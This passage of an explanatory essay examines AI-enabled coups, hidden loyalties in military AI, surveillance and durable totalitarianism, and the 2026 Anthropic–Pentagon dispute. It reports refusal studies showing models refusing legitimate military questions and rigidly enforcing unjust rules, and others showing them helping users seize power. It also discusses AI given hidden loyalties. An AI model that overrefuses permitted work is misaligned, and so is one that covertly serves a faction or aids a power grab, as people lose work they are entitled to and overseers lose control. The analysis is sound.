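Having several suppliers is a better defence against hidden loyalties, because one compromised company would control only part of the force. Davidson also suggests letting one company's AI operate a robot while another company's AI can shut it down. Forethought replies that competing weapons makers might all rely on the same leading AI to design their products. Rising costs could also reduce the number of leading developers.

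Competition among suppliers protects much less against loyalty that is required openly. If every contract requires machines that put the president's orders first, eight competing suppliers will all deliver machines that do so.

Forethought hoped that companies could include protections against coups in their contracts, and argued that governments could not change these terms unilaterally. Developments in 2026 make this argument less convincing, because a large customer can demand different terms from the start. In January, the Pentagon's new AI strategy required contracts to include "any lawful use" wording, as Defense One (2026) reported. In June, the White House used *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to tell agencies to ensure that no company could disable a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that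 repeatedly acted against the new policy. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many people consider this a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The ban on disabling systems makes a coup by a company harder, because a company that could switch off an army might blackmail the government or help to overthrow it. But the ban would also keep a supplier from stopping its machines if a president misused them.

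Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the figure "very made up". It shows how seriously Davidson takes the danger, but it is weak evidence of how likely a coup is. The estimate rests on two uncertain steps with a chance of roughly 40 per cent each, which would give 16 per cent, not 10. Davidson also wondered whether the risks from presidents and from companies should be added together.

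### Would the machines refuse?

AI might be able to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers can. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight leading models received 322 requests designed to violate the laws of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests. However, these requests were obviously illegal, whereas a leader staging a coup would present every order as lawful.

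*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a power grab by asking 24 American and Chinese models to help change who holds power in settings such as workplaces, markets and governments. When the user wanted to take power from someone else, the models refused 23.6 per cent of the time on average. They refused 13.8 per cent of the time if an individual would lose power and 41.3 per cent if a whole society would.

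The models refused these requests more often when more people would lose power, but far from reliably. Across all the requests that involved power, refusal rates ranged from 1 to 35 per cent depending on the model, so a government that wanted a compliant model could probably find one. The results don't show how often a military AI would join a coup, because some of the requests could be legitimate, none specified illegal means, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

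Models can also follow rules too rigidly. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), models refused to help users get around a rule in about 75 per cent of cases in which the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In more than half of these refusals, the model had considered why the rule might not deserve obedience. An AI with this habit might resist a coup but then enforce the rules of the government that the coup installed.

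Armed forces have ordinary reasons for wanting fewer refusals from AI models. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that many models refuse legitimate military questions, and argues for military models that never refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), another test of military knowledge, also counts a refusal as a failure. Models rarely refused questions in that test, but the ones they refused tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how to treat detainees.

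These complaints are reasonable, because a soldier who asks how to treat a prisoner needs an answer. But an AI could explain everything in a military manual and still refuse an order to surround a parliament. If developers train it never to refuse anything, they remove its refusals to carry out orders along with its refusals to answer questions.

### Dividing control of the machines

Forethought's safeguards try to ensure that no small group ever controls enough AI to seize power.

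| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | No single person commands enough machines for a coup | Shared command may be too slow in a war |
| Hidden loyalty | Independent inspectors examine the AI and the records of its training; the army uses several suppliers | Inspectors may have too little access or weaker tools |
| Hackers taking over military systems | Defenders use the best AI to find and repair flaws first | Many systems may share a flaw that nobody has found |
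| Exclusive access to the best AI | Legislators, inspectors and other parts of government have access too | Wider access makes theft and misuse more likely |

Command could be divided in two ways. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, as they now command small groups of soldiers. Or a large force could be set up so that several people would have to approve any order to it, and a court might be able to veto the order. In the earlier example, an AI with an 80 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order controlled all ten battalions. If five officials also had to approve the order, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of approving, all five would do so only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). This protection depends on the officials' independence, and would be much weaker if the president had appointed all five and could dismiss them.

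Forethought also proposes an off-switch that works even if the AI itself misbehaves. The 2026 memorandum would probably allow this if the government held the switch. But if only the president controlled it, nobody could use it against the president, so another institution would need a switch too. An enemy would then have another target to attack, and whoever held a switch could disarm the country.

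A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought argues that they would still help, because some leaders might seize power only if it were easy. Removing safeguards would also alert others, as long as enough of them still had the power to object.

### Who decides what is lawful?

If an AI can refuse orders from an illegitimate government, it can also refuse orders from a legitimate one. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is illegal, and the AI refuses 95 per cent of illegal orders but also mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of legal ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 legal ones and probably the illegal one. Since about 99 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes, commanders would reasonably demand a way to override them, which a leader staging a coup could then use.

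Forethought considers several ways to handle unclear cases and finds problems with all of them. The AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give the writers enormous power, especially if they had undisclosed intentions. It could predict how a court would rule, but then the judges could stage a coup. If a real supreme court claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the army would probably ignore it, but this AI would obey. The AI could also interpret the law for itself, but it might then act on an unnoticed loophole.

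A more promising option is for the AI to predict what a court would decide if its members acted in good faith, though good faith is hard to define. Forethought most firmly recommends testing both the AI and its rules on a huge number of unusual cases before any army uses them.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raised the opposite worry that AI might enforce the law too faithfully. The United States, for example, began with an illegal rebellion. If California tried to secede today, people would argue, bargain or fight over it, but an AI-run military would already have some built-in tendency to support one side. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of "follow the law" might prevent too much change. An AI-run military that did nothing in a constitutional crisis would not be neutral either, because its inaction would help whoever was winning.

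The White House memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable" and to respect the chain of command, which it defines as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". It does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful when the president and a court disagree. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its 2023 rules on autonomous weapons.

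The conflict between safety and obedience is less severe for operations at home. An army may have only minutes to respond to a foreign missile attack, but a legitimate government hardly ever needs to surround its own parliament that quickly, so waiting for several people to approve such an order would do little harm. Forethought tentatively suggests a stricter rule, under which fully autonomous weapons could never fire on a country's own citizens and only human soldiers could deal with an uprising. The country would then have to keep enough human soldiers for this. A leader might also try to get around the rule by claiming that protesters were foreign invaders, whom the machines could still fight at home.

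## A surveillance state that cannot be overthrown

A group that seized power with an army of machines would still have to keep it. Most totalitarian governments of the twentieth century fell or softened within a few decades. A totalitarian government tries to remake its subjects according to an official ideology, using a single party, police terror and control of the press, the army and the economy. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, uses the term "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that lasts many millennia or forever. The organization considers this at least as bad as extinction, because millions or billions of people would have very little hope of anything better.

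### Why past regimes did not last

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). It has five steps:

1. The totalitarian regimes of the past could have lasted much longer than they did.
2. Their main weakness was succession, because new leaders did not share the old ones' commitment.
3. New leaders lost faith largely because they could see that freer countries were richer and happier.
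4. A regime would not have this weakness if there were no freer countries, or if technology guaranteed loyal successors.
5. Political and technical change could bring about either condition.

Caplan doubts that hardship and popular anger brought these regimes down. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Communist rule was very secure while both were starving millions, and reform came from inside the party when conditions were comparatively good. Nikita Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands after Mao's death, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Caplan thinks more ruthless colleagues could have prevented reform by considering only hardliners for Gorbachev's post, or by having Deng killed.

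The evidence is thin, because there have been few such regimes and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one case. Caplan may also dismiss economic failure too quickly. If party leaders lost faith in their system because other countries were richer, poor economic performance helped end it by weakening the elite's belief in it rather than by causing a revolt.

A regime can hide how people live elsewhere by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But it then struggles to borrow ideas from abroad, and its neighbours may eventually become strong enough to overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would never see a better way to live. Caplan therefore considers world government the greatest political danger, even if it began democratically.

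Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. The estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Together, these estimates imply at most a one in five chance that a single world state will form. Caplan calls them guesses, but they show how much of the argument depends on rival countries disappearing.

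Surveillance plays only a small part in the argument. Caplan wrote that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its population in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras cannot detect private doubts. So anyone who thinks AI-enabled surveillance could make a regime permanent has to show that it would do more than catch dissidents.

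### What AI adds to cameras and wiretaps

Secret police have long been able to record more than they could review. Suppose a government records one hour of conversation a day from each of 100 million people. Listening to everything would take 12.5 million analysts working eight hours a day. If software transcribes the recordings and passes on one hour in every 100,000, 125 analysts are enough. The number of people willing to listen then no longer limits how many recordings the government can use.

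AI can also connect records that mean little separately. A face at a demonstration, a phone that was nearby, a bank transfer and a joke in a private message may be stored in four databases. Software that links them can list a person's friends and suggest which are likely to attend the next demonstration.

AI surveillance could weaken Caplan's objection. A program that analysed everything an official had written and said over 20 years might detect a loss of conviction that colleagues had missed, and a ruler could use it to screen candidates for promotion. But the program would still have to infer belief from behaviour, and ambitious officials would learn to sound loyal even in private, which would make their words less informative. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian regimes are already afraid to report bad news, and a ruler who monitored every conversation would probably hear even less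 of it.

Mistakes would be common. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million people are organising opposition, and the software flags 90 per cent of them but also 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 organisers and about 100,000 other people, so only about 8 per cent of those flagged would be organisers. A court that required evidence would reject most of these cases. A government that relies on fear could question all 109,000 people, but punishing them all would give loyal citizens less reason to stay loyal.

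### Closing the ways out

AI would have to do more than help the police, because regimes can end in several ways.

| How a regime can end | What AI might change | Why the way out might stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Police identify organisers before a crowd gathers | Crowds can form without organisers, and opponents can use AI too |
| Defection by officials or soldiers | Software watches them, and machines replace those who refuse orders | The people who run the software can defect |
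| Succession | An AI continues the founder's policies | Rivals may fight over who controls the AI |
| Economic failure | Machines do the work of an unwilling population | The country may still fall behind freer ones |
| Outside pressure | A lead in weapons deters other states | Other states may catch up |

80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could put an AI in charge of the army and the surveillance system, with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Digital error correction, which detects and repairs accidental changes in stored data, could help preserve those goals. But even if the program is preserved exactly, it is unclear how it would apply the dictator's wishes to situations the dictator never imagined. The dictator would also have to give the AI these powers while still alive, and it could then use them to carry out a coup.

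Outside pressure may be the hardest to remove. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, suggested in a 2006 paper that the first country to make a breakthrough in a technology such as AI could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would prevent any country from keeping a monopoly for long enough. Experts disagree in the same way about whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear deterrence.

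80,000 Hours puts the overall chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. It assumes that a dictator with the necessary technology who tried to rule permanently would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, partly because others would resist. Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over 1,000 years comes to about 0.5 per cent a century if spread evenly. The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, but 80,000 Hours used a highly simplified calculation and Caplan relied on personal judgement.

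### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress dissent comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The study uses 9,267 reports of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. About 28,000 of the contracts were between police or other security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. In one, signed in August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

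Local police bought more of this AI in the three months after unrest, so a simple comparison would show a lot of AI in places with a lot of unrest, even if the AI reduced unrest. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which varies independently of police purchases. Thunder, rain and wind affect whether people take to the streets when unrest is already occurring elsewhere in the country. The researchers could then test whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already accumulated more AI.

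When the police's stock of AI was larger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a quantity varies, the effect of such weather on unrest was about a quarter smaller. This estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The reduction was larger when police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues say the weather's effect was then cut in half, although the coefficients they report imply a cut of 60 to 70 per cent. Cameras without AI made no measurable difference, which supports the idea that the ability to process the pictures matters more than the pictures do.

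The weather was random, but police purchases of AI were not, so something else about the places that bought it might explain the result. The researchers checked several possibilities and found no clear effect from earlier unrest or from AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals. After buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This fits the claim that software reduces a government's need for human watchers, though the police are far from being replaced.

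The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Who buys surveillance AI

A later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), counted 1,636 international deals for facial-recognition and related AI between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting countries and 136 importing ones. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China's share was only about 15 per cent, so restricting Chinese sales alone would leave many other suppliers.

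Strong democracies bought this technology in an average of 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies, which are often poorer. But autocracies and weak democracies made more deals with China, averaging 2.2 compared with 1.6 for strong democracies. In years of unrest, autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI, but not more of China's other advanced technology.

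These purchases coincided with a broader decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may not have caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more authoritarian may buy cameras while it weakens courts and elections. Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. The counts come mainly from public announcements and include sales to private companies. They track where the technology went but not how often anyone used it for repression.

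### From fewer protests to permanent rule

A government that prevents some local protests has not necessarily become harder to overthrow. Going by the averages in the Chinese study, only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, or threats, such as a threat to boycott. Beraja and colleagues state that they are not claiming China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their data cover seven years under one ruling party, with no succession crisis or military defeat.

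A simple calculation shows how large the gap is. Suppose that revolt, defection, a succession crisis, economic failure and outside pressure each have an independent and constant 1 per cent chance per year of ending a regime.

| Invented case | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year for each of the five | 20 years | Practically zero |
| Revolt becomes a quarter less likely | 21 years | Practically zero |
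| Revolt becomes impossible | 25 years | Practically zero |
| Only a succession crisis remains possible | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.01% a year for each of the five | 2,000 years | 61% |

Even a perfect defence against revolt would extend a regime's life by only about five years. The regime would need to make all five dangers extremely small to have a good chance of lasting 1,000 years.

The dangers to such a regime are linked. On Caplan's account, removing every freer country would end outside pressure and also make new leaders less likely to lose faith, so one change could reduce several dangers together. These links can also make a regime fragile, because if a single AI system watches the population, screens officials and commands the army, one flaw or one disloyal engineer could expose the regime to several of them at once.

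The Chinese evidence therefore supports the claim that AI can make local repression more effective with fewer staff. It is almost no help in judging whether repression could become permanent, because that depends on events the study did not include.

### States that no longer need their citizens

People could lose control of their government without a coup or a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote and partly because governments need their work. As AI takes over that work, the need could disappear while elections continue.

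Governments depend on their people in three ways. They need taxes, most of which come from people's work and spending, so they have a reason to keep people educated and productive. They need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. They also need people to write, interpret and enforce laws, which gives officials and judges some discretion. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence while helping the state predict unrest and stop it early.

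Suppose a government gets three-quarters of its revenue from taxing people's work, and half of all workers go on strike. It loses 37.5 per cent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI does most of the work and taxes on people's work provide only a tenth of revenue, the same strike costs the government 5 per cent. The government then has much less reason to listen to the strikers, even though their right to strike is unchanged.

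Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep powerful groups loyal. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a large income from outside the tax system. But Norwegians still staff their country's courts, police and army, so Norway does not show what would happen if machines did that work too.

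This scenario could come about without anyone intending it. A government may automate its offices to save money and its army to keep up with rivals. Politicians may rely on AI to draft laws that have become too complicated for them to understand. Crime might fall and public services might improve, so voters might have little reason to object until they wanted to change something important. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the extreme version, the state treats them as a nuisance, and they may struggle to get basic necessities.

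Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters would struggle to protect themselves by passing laws, because companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Each loss of voters' influence would make the next harder to prevent. The argument requires AI that can replace people across most of the economy and government, and they offer no measurements of how fast this might happen. They say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The usual protections against a coup would not help much, since every step could be legal and popular.

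### When surveillance might be the only protection

Some people might accept intense surveillance because they feared something worse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass and metal, and physicists would have kept rediscovering the method. Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance. A future discovery, perhaps in biology, might make mass destruction possible with materials that are easy to get.

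The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The danger comes from three features of the present world:

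- States cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this destructive minority. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9 per cent, eight cities would still be lost. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die, so the police would have to discover almost every attempt in advance.

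Bostrom describes a surveillance system that might stop people from using a dangerous discovery to cause a catastrophe. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived, and a human officer would look at anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output. Building the system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of its powers unused, but concedes that even this would make oppression more likely.

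The system would also give a government most of what it needed to suppress opposition. Because it would have to work in every country, Bostrom sees a need for stronger global governance to deal with states that refuse. Caplan warned of a similar danger, that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the reason for creating a world government. On Caplan's figures, going from today's number of countries to one would raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1 to 25 per cent. If totalitarianism is as bad as the destruction of civilisation, a world government would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of destruction by about 25 percentage points. Bostrom's proposal does not strictly require a single world state, so it might increase the risk of totalitarianism by less.

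Bostrom presents the danger as one reason for more surveillance, to be weighed against other considerations, and does not say that the world should build this system. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. An online critique, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technology need not keep advancing. The number of such people matters much more if an attack needs a team, equipment or years of training than if one person is enough. Surveillance of individuals would also do little about governments, which hold the most destructive weapons today. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that stronger control at home might make wars between states worse.

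### Monitoring that reveals less

Narrower measures could reduce some of these dangers without recording everyone's life. Bostrom suggests background checks in certain biology laboratories and licences for amateur genetic engineering. Governments could also require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would not stop someone from building a weapon out of glass and metal, but they address a danger that experts can already foresee.

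AI could make broader monitoring less intrusive. Software could examine recordings and show an officer only the few that appeared to involve a serious crime. In Bostrom's system, it would also blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Other software and human inspectors would watch the officers for abuse.

The weakness is that whoever controls the software decides what it looks for. Cameras that look for bomb-making today could look for trade-union meetings after an update, and the people wearing them might never know. A system that checks DNA orders is safer in this respect because it collects no images, so no update could make it recognise faces. Limits on what a system collects are therefore harder to undo than limits on what it reports.

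A government that collects recordings of people could divide control over that data. A court might hold one of the keys needed to reveal a name, and an independent body might have to approve and publish any change in what the software searches for. These safeguards would work only while the court and the independent body could refuse the government, and a ruler who took control of both would have a complete surveillance system.

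Caplan preferred to leave new technology in private hands, scrutinise governments' use of it closely and keep many countries independent. Separate national systems that exchanged only warnings would fit this approach better than one global system, because a government that turned repressive would control only its own system. But if a single person could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else, and other governments would have a strong reason to force it to comply.

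## The Iran war and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Events in early 2026 tested many of these scenarios' assumptions about the speed of war, human review and who sets the limits on AI use. On 27 February the American government ordered its agencies to stop using AI made by Anthropic, which had refused to allow two uses of its model Claude. The next day the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the American military's targeting system was reportedly still using Claude.

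### A thousand targets in a day

The Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence, flags possible targets and helps officers choose how to strike them. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children.

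The Pentagon has not published its own account of the cause. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a Jerusalem Post article relaying a CNN report, describes delays in a related intelligence review. Stewart and Ali reported in July that lawmakers were demanding the investigation's findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Newsweek writes that the findings were still secret as of 26 November.

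Most of what is publicly known comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the unreleased review. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, relays these findings, but its headline overstates them. The officials listed AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not publicly endorsed their account.

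Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This could be true even if Bloomberg is right, because software can process an outdated record correctly and still recommend the wrong building.

Even less is known about Claude's part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role Claude had played in this one, if any. His claim not to know is believable because, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), nobody in a lawsuit over the contract dispute disputed that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude. Claude might have summarised reports about the site, ranked it among other targets or played no part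 in the strike, and probably only the military's records could show which.

### What a human approval is worth

David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision on Minab, though he was not speaking for the investigation. Even if he is right, the approval proves only that someone had the authority. A person also needs time and information to control the use of force.

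A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours does not by itself show that the approvals were a formality. A single officer could not have properly checked one target every 86 seconds, but 100 people working 12 hours each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets or for how long.

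The reported causes point more towards poor information. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets were mistakes, reviewers with recent pictures might catch nine, but reviewers using the same outdated file as the software might miss all ten, however long they took. More time would help only if they used it to look for new evidence and had enough staff to do so. People's tendency to trust machine advice makes that search less likely. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in the strike a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

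Scenario studies usually attribute haste to the enemy's speed. That explanation fits a hunt for mobile missile launchers, which may drive away within minutes, but not a strike on a fixed target such as a school. The United States also chose when the war would begin, so it could have checked fixed targets days earlier with little military disadvantage. The speed of the opening strikes therefore does not excuse a failure to check the school.

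The strike resembles the start of the chain of events that SIPRI described, in which a human acts on mistaken information from software during a conventional war. It provides little evidence about how such a mistake could lead to nuclear war, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They banned only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly attacks that no human decides on. For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200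 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed a wider rollout of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

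Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the "supply-chain risk" label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

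Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the label. In it, he called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare mainly because it considered Claude too unreliable for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. It objected to domestic surveillance because the law was not written for what AI makes possible. Some monitoring may be lawful only because it used to require too many people to be a serious threat, and AI removes the need for those people.

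The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military operates within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of software that missions depend on, because commanders can't be certain what they will be able to do. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

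The objection to private control is serious. Voters can't remove Amodei, and another company might use the same power to withhold software from a defensive operation it disliked. But refusing to sell for a particular use, under terms known in advance, is different from stopping an operation. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere, as Hegseth pointed out, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. If the Pentagon had to phone for permission, that would come closer to a veto, though the call would have been a way to get an exception to the ban. The objection is stronger if one company's model is much better than the others, because buying elsewhere then means accepting a worse one.

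NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have barely restricted it at first. The dispute was about who would decide borderline cases and who could change the rules later. Contractual limits could change only if both parties agreed, but under an "all lawful uses" clause, a new law or legal opinion could expand the permitted uses without Anthropic's consent.

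### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had labelled it under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, protects sensitive military information systems, and a company can challenge its use in a federal district court. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets a company take its challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Lawfare explains.

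On 27 August Rita Lin, a district judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Michael's memo had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that Anthropic was unique only in disagreeing publicly with the Pentagon.

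Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that open disagreement over a contract does not fit this definition, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the Pentagon had violated procedure by not explaining why milder measures would be inadequate, and by relying on a risk assessment from Michael when its own rules required one from its intelligence chief. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

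The ruling gave Anthropic less control over military policy than the company's critics feared. Lin confirmed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. She did not decide whether limits on the use of a product are themselves protected speech, according to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), an article from a digital-rights group that supported the company in court. The government therefore may not punish a company for criticising it, but a company that insists on limits to how its product is used has no right to keep its contract.

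On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) summarises the majority's reasons in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that weighing such risks was a matter for the president and the secretary of war.

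The evidence of blocked tasks is weaker than it sounds. The incident described in the California case involved a public-health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

| Question | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
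|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Was Anthropic the kind of risk that law covers? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon saw as essential |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What happened to the label? | The judge set it aside, along with the wider ban | It stands |

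Both results can stand because they concern separate labels under separate laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. It may not use Section 3252 to do this, and it may not forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. Lin's ruling also covers the civilian agencies that cut off Claude on Trump's order.

The courts' reasoning is much harder to reconcile, because they looked at the same events and disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. They also drew opposite conclusions from the difficulty of seeing inside an AI model. Lin thought this difficulty gave the Pentagon no reason to single out Anthropic, because every such model is opaque. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that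 unpredictable AI and a lack of trust in its maker could be reason enough. If that view prevails, the government could use the same argument against almost any AI company it distrusts.

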